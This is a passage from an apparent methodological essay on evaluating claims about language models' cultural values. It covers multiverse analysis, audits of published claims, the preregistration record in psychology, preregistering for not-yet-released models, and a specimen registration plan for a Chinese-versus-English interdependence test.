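| A and B in Chinese | −1 | 2,780 of 5,000 | 0.56 |
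| Gap in English and gap in Chinese | 6 | 2 of 5,000 | 0.0004 |

The test of all 144 specifications finds nothing, although there is a clear difference in English and clear evidence that language changes it.

A graph can also show the comparison with shuffled data. A guide to the specr software package on R-universe plots the real curve beside low, middle and high curves from simulated data with no effect.

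### Who decides what goes in?

Including poor specifications can hide a true effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that five choices with two options each make a multiverse 32 times larger. If one option is better for each choice, only 3% of the specifications use the better option all five times. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4%. If the true gap between two models were 5 points, but any inferior option reduced it to zero, the median gap across such a multiverse would be zero.

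This seems to have happened in political science. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran a multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that results in the field vary enormously. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What’s a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a reanalysis by Auspurg, who first chose one precise research question. Many of the specifications had no justification for that question, and these had produced much of the variation.

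But someone has to decide which specifications are poor, and that restores the freedom the method was meant to remove. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of Orben and Przybylski, who used specification curves on three large surveys and found little association between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of the choices, made their own curves from the same surveys, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being. A researcher could also pad a multiverse with near-duplicates. In a thought experiment in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an analyst with a billion observations creates a million specifications by dropping a different ordinary observation each time. The results agree almost perfectly, but their agreement isn't evidence that the finding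 is robust.

A multiverse analysis cannot settle such disputes, but it makes their source easier to find. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that two researchers may disagree about which analyses are valid, or they may agree but have reported different ones. Publishing full specification curves removes the second source. Linde and colleagues suggest limiting the first by having independent experts check the list of specifications before anyone runs them.

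How much the list matters also depends on the purpose. A researcher criticising a published result needs only to show that other plausible choices would have produced a different one. Estimating the true gap between two models requires every specification to measure that gap properly. Rohrer and colleagues consider the method more useful for criticism and warn against taking it too seriously as a way to draw conclusions. That seems right for research on models' values, where nobody has established which questionnaire, if any, measures individualism in a model.

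Counting every specification equally is also arbitrary. The 68% in the example is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the researcher adds British English as a third language and gets the same results as for American English. The share of positive gaps rises from 98 of 144 to 169 of 216, or 78%, although she has learned almost nothing new. If she instead weights the two original languages by use, and 90% of users write in English, the share is 92.5%.

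Rohrer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hall and colleagues to ignore the frequencies and treat any result from a justified specification as possible, even if only one specification produces it. This avoids the problem of weights, but it requires readers to be confident that every specification is justified. In the example, it would also make the clear English result doubtful, because 1 of the 72 English specifications gave a gap of −0.5.

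Ranking the choices by importance is more useful, because it shows which weights are worth arguing about. The average gap stays between 1.5 and 2.5 however the two treatments of refusals are weighted, but it can fall anywhere from −1 to 5 depending on how the languages are weighted.

Researchers have often ranked choices by fitting a regression that predicts the results from the options. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, show that this ranking can be wrong when the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose that putting "disagree" first raises the gap by 4 points if there is a neutral answer and lowers it by 4 points if there isn't. Order then changes every result, but its average effect is zero, so a simple regression would rank it as unimportant.

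The DECIDE method compares specifications that differ only in the choice being studied, as in the example above. It measures the spread of results within each set of these specifications, then averages the spreads. To isolate the part of the choice's effect that doesn't depend on other choices, it first averages the results for each option, then measures the spread of those averages.

In the hurricane data, whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale was the third most important of seven choices. But only 0.1% of its influence remained after averaging over the other choices, and the regression ranked it last. The regression explained only about half of the variation in the results, so its rankings deserved little trust.

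DECIDE can also give options unequal weights, or rank choices by the largest change they cause instead of the average. The largest change matters if a claim has to hold in every justified specification. However, Rewolinski and colleagues note that the scores depend on which choices are in the multiverse. If a researcher never varies the language, no ranking can show that language matters.

### Three published studies, run again

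Linde and colleagues applied the method to three recent studies from computational social science, which uses large data sets and complex models to study society. Two of the studies made one claim each, and the third made two.

| Published claim | Specifications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News media write more about China in countries that trade more with it | 144 | All estimates positive, about two-thirds of them larger than the original |
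| Helpful children are more likely to have friends in class | 324 | Clearly positive in all but 5 |
| Children tend to befriend classmates who are about as helpful as they are | 324 | Clearly supported in 47 |
| Politicians from left-leaning German parties express more warmth and concern for others | 960 | Mostly in the original direction, but many estimates not clearly different from zero |

The claim about similar friends depended mostly on how the researchers measured similarity. When they used the absolute difference between two children's scores, as in the original study, 41 of 162 specifications supported the claim, but only 6 did with the squared difference. Some specifications failed to support it because they had too little data. The original analysis used the 12 of 34 classrooms where the statistical model worked properly, but some specifications left only three. A non-significant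 result from three classrooms is weak evidence against the claim.

The study of politicians is the most relevant to research on models' values, because language models were among the tools that classified the sentences. One of them, Teuken, left more than half of the sentences unclassified in every specification. These failures were uneven across the parties compared, so excluding them could create a difference between parties or hide one. Refusals pose the same problem in a study of values. If a model refuses mostly in one language or on one topic, the treatment of refusals could matter far more than the 2% in the invented example.

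Linde and colleagues chose studies with public data and code, so their results can't show how often published findings are robust. A larger project by Aczel and colleagues, which Rewolinski and colleagues cite, had independent analysts reanalyse the original data for 100 social science findings, at least five times per finding. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect.

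Some studies of models' values run partial multiverse analyses, such as Libovický's, which uses four set-ups. Cummins's study comes closest to a full one, but it concerns silicon samples, so testing the claim that one model is more individualist than another needs a separate design.

### Auditing the published claims

To estimate how many cultural claims are robust, researchers would have to sample them at random, because picking famous or suspicious papers would give a misleading rate. They could list every paper since 2023 that makes one of the four types of claim from the start of this discussion: that a model resembles certain countries, that two models differ, that a model changes with the prompt's language, or that a persona reproduces a group's answers. They would then draw 15 papers at random for each type and take the first claim of that type in each abstract. With 60 claims, the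 estimated share that is robust would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. For each type alone, the margin would be about 25 points, which is only enough to distinguish "most" from "few".

Before running anything, two people should independently write down what each paper compares, the direction of the difference it claims, and which model versions and languages it covers. If they disagree about a paper, its claim is ambiguous, and the audit should record that as a finding.

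The team should then run the original specification exactly as published. If this doesn't reproduce the original result, the cause may be a coding error, a changed model or details missing from the paper. If the result does reproduce but disappears under other defensible choices, it is fragile.

The team could follow Steegen et al. and take the alternatives from published work, for example any option that at least three papers in the sample used. The original authors could object to an option before seeing its effect, and outside experts would decide whether to keep it. This matters because people who repeat studies can also bias the outcome through their choices. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, warn that the usual remedies, including preregistration, do not adequately address this bias.

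Control claims would offer some protection. The team could include a difference that other evidence strongly supports, such as models describing China's government more favourably in Chinese. If this claim fails, the specifications are probably too poor to detect real differences. The team could also enter one model twice under different names. If the two entries appear to differ, the audit's test is too lenient.

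The analysis would take modest resources. The invented example has 24 sets of answers to 20 statements from each of two models. At ten runs each, that is 9,600 short answers per claim, or 576,000 for 60 claims of similar size. Most of the work would be reading the papers and writing the code, and AI systems could now do much of that. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four language models run nearly 5,000 complete analyses of three data sets, and an AI auditor approved two-thirds of them.

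The prompts given to AI analysts can also change their results. Depending on the data set, analysts encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told the hypothesis was implausible. Prompts still shifted the results among approved analyses. An audit should therefore give the AI a fixed list of specifications to run, and publish the prompts along with the code.

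Steegen et al. set no threshold for calling a result robust, but an audit that counts robust claims needs one. It might count a claim as robust if the effect has the claimed sign in at least 90% of the specifications that address the same question and the shuffling test gives a significant result. Any threshold is arbitrary, so the team should choose it in advance and publish the full curves so that readers can apply a different one.

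Many of the models will no longer be available. Linde and colleagues did not run DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o again even though the study of politicians had used them, because they consider results from such hosted models impossible to reproduce. What an audit can do depends on what survives:

- If the developer released the model's parameters, the team can run every specification on the original model.
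- If only the original answers survive, it can vary the scoring and the treatment of refusals. In the invented example, that leaves 6 of the 144 specifications.
- If neither survives, it can test the developer's current model, but this shows only whether the claim holds now. A different result wouldn't mean that the original paper was wrong.

Claims that the team can't test should stay in the count. Suppose 20 of the 60 claims concern models that are no longer available, and 24 of the other 40 prove robust. The robust share is 60% of testable claims, but for the whole sample it could be from 24 of 60 (40%) to 44 of 60 (73%). This uncertainty would add to the sampling error and will grow as developers withdraw more models.

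## What can preregistration prevent, and what can it not?

A researcher preregisters her plan before she has any answers, whereas an audit checks claims after publication. In the simplest form, she uploads the plan to a public registry without review. For a registered report, she submits it to a journal, which reviews it and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so it can't reject the study for finding nothing.

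### The record in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

The 96% is too high to be an unselected record. Suppose that a share h of hypotheses is true, and that studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. The share of positive results is then

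0.80h + 0.05(1 − h)

Even if every hypothesis were true, the figure would be only 80%. A figure of 44% requires only that about half be true, which is more believable. But researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

The evidence for preregistration without review is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies didn't have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors.

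One possible reason is that researchers often depart from their plans without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plans, and only one fully disclosed its departures. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of a small sample, kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

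Departing from a preregistered plan can improve a study, for example when the data don't suit the planned test. But a reader who doesn't know about the departure will mistake an unplanned analysis for a planned one. Researchers also have a reason not to disclose departures. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 17% of psychologists who had preregistered a study reported that departing from a plan had damaged their credibility.

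### When the pilot is the study

Preregistration protects a study of people because the data don't exist yet. If a pilot with 50 students shows a difference by chance, the next 50 students probably won't show it.

A preregistered study of a language model can still repeat a chance finding if the researcher has already tested that model. Suppose she tries twenty prompts and one of them makes the model look more collectivist in Chinese. She then registers that prompt, runs the study on the same model and gets almost the same answers. She has followed her plan exactly, but she chose the one prompt in twenty that had already shown the difference.

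*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) quotes an objection by Horton and colleagues that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it, because anyone who doubts the result can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages researchers from searching for a result. Published code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal the prompts that the researcher tried and dropped.

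Vaccaro demonstrated the danger by testing nine models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index she used, but the models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1 across 2,430 specifications. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree, each from a different company, and present the agreement as a robustness check.

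In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore state how many prompts and models they tried before registering. They also give the exact prompts, the rules for refusals and the full version name of each model, since a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions. Companies can withdraw a model during a study, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 while Tao and colleagues were testing it, so researchers should register what they will do if that happens.

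None of this stops a dishonest researcher, who can leave out the pilots or register ten plans and publish the one that works. Registries make the second trick harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public.

### A careful plan for a bad question

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran into a different problem in an early preregistered study of a language model, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 psychology studies that the large Many Labs 2 project had repeated with people, and ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.

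Park and colleagues could analyse only eight of the 14 studies as planned. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of these, and the people in Many Labs 2 had reproduced it in four, so the model did about as well as people on this count. The other six could not be analysed because at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question. A pilot of a few dozen runs would have revealed this, so banning pilots is not the solution.

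One of the six studies compared the moral views of liberals and conservatives. GPT-3.5 described its politics as strongly conservative, the last option on the list, in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, it described its politics as strongly liberal, which was now the last option, in 99.3% of runs.

The version with the answer options in reverse order was not part of the registered plan. If Park and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that GPT-3.5 is conservative and run only the planned tests, more than a thousand runs would have confirmed it. Preregistration limits the choice between analyses, but it cannot correct a questionnaire that measures a preference for the last option.

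### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying model to be released. Because that model isn't available when they register, they can't run a pilot on it first.

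Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models, including prompts that nudged the model towards a false finding. They counted a result as false if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

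| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and set-up | 197 | 184 |
| Combinations with a false finding | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| False findings that the next model repeated | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The next model blocked about 73% of the false findings. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered a test of their own method, and Grok 4.20, the first model released afterwards, blocked six of seven false findings.

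The first two rows of the table give context for the 73%. With the food diaries, a set-up that had produced a false finding on one model did so on the next about as often as any set-up did, so searching for it had gained the researcher almost nothing. With the peer reviews, searching still doubled her chance of a false finding. Waiting for a new model therefore removes much of the advantage of searching, but in both tasks it would have left her with about a one-in-four chance of a false finding, far above the usual 5%. Part of the reason is that the threshold is still lenient, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time.

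The method also doesn't protect against quirks that the next model shares. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, a combative tone shifted models in the same direction on average. A mistranslated Chinese phrase could likewise distort the answers of next year's models as well as this year's.

In Thomas and colleagues' data, someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model from any of four companies. But waiting for a new model can't test a claim about one that is already available. That requires new questions. The researcher could register a large pool of questions and draw some at random afterwards, which stops her from picking the favourable ones. The draw is useless, however, if she has already run the whole pool, because a random sample will have roughly the average she has already seen. It is safer for another team to write the questions after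 she registers, and safer still for that team to run the study.

Khan and colleagues recommend that tests of cultural alignment use both preregistration and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a result. For example, when they retested GPT-4o with a neutral option added, its ranking of lives by country disappeared. If every version of the question had forced a choice, neither preregistering the test nor using a newer model would have exposed that weakness.

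### A preregistered study of cultural norms

Eriksson and colleagues preregistered their study of everyday norms in two stages. The first plan, from September 2025, covered the collection of GPT-5's answers but stated no hypotheses. Two patterns in those answers then became predictions for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers registered on 13 April 2026:

- The models' estimates would vary less between societies than the survey's ratings do. This required the 95% interval for the ratio of the two spreads to lie entirely below 1.
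- The models would be more accurate about behaviours that people criticise as vulgar, with p below 0.05 after controlling for how much societies differ.

Both predictions held for all three models. The first was fairly safe, because GPT-5's ratio had been only 0.49. The second could more easily have failed, but the partial correlations were between 0.48 and 0.54. All the models estimated norms for the same 15 behaviours and were compared with the same survey, so the result extends the pattern to other models but doesn't show whether it holds for other behaviours.

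Eriksson and colleagues disclosed their departures from the plan. For example, they had intended to run every model without reasoning, but Gemini reasoned on every call even at the lowest setting. All three models were already available when the team registered the plan, so readers have to trust that nobody had already tried the questions on them. Testing Claude Opus 4.7, which was released three days after registration, would have removed that doubt.

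### A specimen registration

The invented plan below tests whether models are more interdependent in Chinese than in English, as Lu, Song and Zhang claimed of GPT-4 and ERNIE.

| Field | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A model's interdependence score is higher in Chinese than in English. |
| Models | The first general-purpose model that each of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot) releases within six months of registration, excluding small and specialised versions. The team records the exact version and saves every reply. |
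| Pilots | 14 prompts on three current models. The main study reuses none of the pilot statements. |
| Statements | After registration, a second team writes 120 statements without trying them on any model. A random draw selects 80, of which 40 put the group first and 40 reject doing so. |
| Wordings | 20 blocks of four statements, two of each kind. Each block has its own instruction and its own translator. Ten blocks start in English and ten in Chinese. No prompt mentions a country or assigns a role. |
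| Runs | Six per statement in each language, at the default temperature. Half list "strongly agree" first. |
| Score | Agreement from 1 to 7, reversed for statements that reject putting the group first, then averaged. |
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.3 points |
| Analysis | For each model, the Chinese score minus the English score in each block, and a 90% confidence interval for the average of the 20 differences. |
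| Refusals | One retry. If any statement has fewer than four usable answers in either language, its block drops out. A model with fewer than 16 blocks left gets no verdict. |

The confidence interval determines the verdict:

| Lower end | Upper end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.3 or more | Supports the claim |
| 0 or less | 0.3 or more | Undecided |
| Above −0.3 | Below 0.3 | Against: any difference is too small to matter |
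| −0.3 or less | Below 0.3 | Against: no meaningful increase, and possibly a decrease |

Without the equivalence test in the third row, the team could treat every failure to find an effect as inconclusive, and no result would count against the claim.

Each model gets its own verdict because models can move in opposite directions, as Claude and Gemini did in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*. To test the claim that Chinese has this effect on models in general, the team could require support from at least five of the six models and treat the claim as failed if two verdicts go against it.

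The smallest difference that matters is set in points rather than standard deviations, because a shift of only 0.12 points counted as an effect of d = 0.34 in the study by Hu and colleagues. The threshold is 0.3 points, which means that the model's answers move one step on about three statements in ten. Another researcher might prefer 0.2 or 0.5, but preregistration prevents anyone from changing the threshold once the results are in.

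The plan has 20 blocks because ten would be too few. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 across blocks, the 90% interval extends about 0.15 either side of the average with 20 blocks and 0.23 with ten. If language has no effect, the equivalence test would then succeed roughly 90% of the time with 20 blocks but only about 40% with ten. More runs would hardly help. The whole study needs 5,760 short answers from the six models.

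This plan deals with several of the artefacts described earlier. A general tendency to agree cancels out between the two kinds of statement, and a single odd translation affects only one block. But the plan can't establish that agreeing with statements about groups is related to how a model treats a user's family or colleagues, which would need a separate test of behaviour.

### What studies of values report now

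Many studies of models' values omit information more basic than what a preregistration would require. Didenko and colleagues found reliability statistics for only three of fourteen instruments, those of Kovač and colleagues, Rozado, and Nguyen and Ahmad. Rozado, for example, gave political tests to 24 models ten times each and found a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8%.

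Didenko and colleagues' own table suggests that three is a strict count. Four more of the fourteen offer related evidence:

- Trhlik and colleagues measured how well rankings of models agreed across contexts, though for emotions and personality rather than values.
- STONIC compared its results with random permutations and used resampling to estimate uncertainty.
- CCD-Bench, a set of open-ended cultural dilemmas, also came with resampling intervals.
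- Zhang and Han repeated their trials.

On a generous count, half of the instruments come with some evidence about stability or precision, and the table lists none for the rest. CDEval, a test based on Hofstede's dimensions, asked GPT-4 each question once and asserted that its answers were stable. Another study compared four models with 66,018 survey respondents using one answer per question.

Researchers can't preregister a study they have already published, but anyone can preregister a replication with new questions and wordings. If the original model is no longer available, the replication will have to use current ones. Testing current models may be more useful anyway for many of the best-known results, which concern models from 2023 and 2024.
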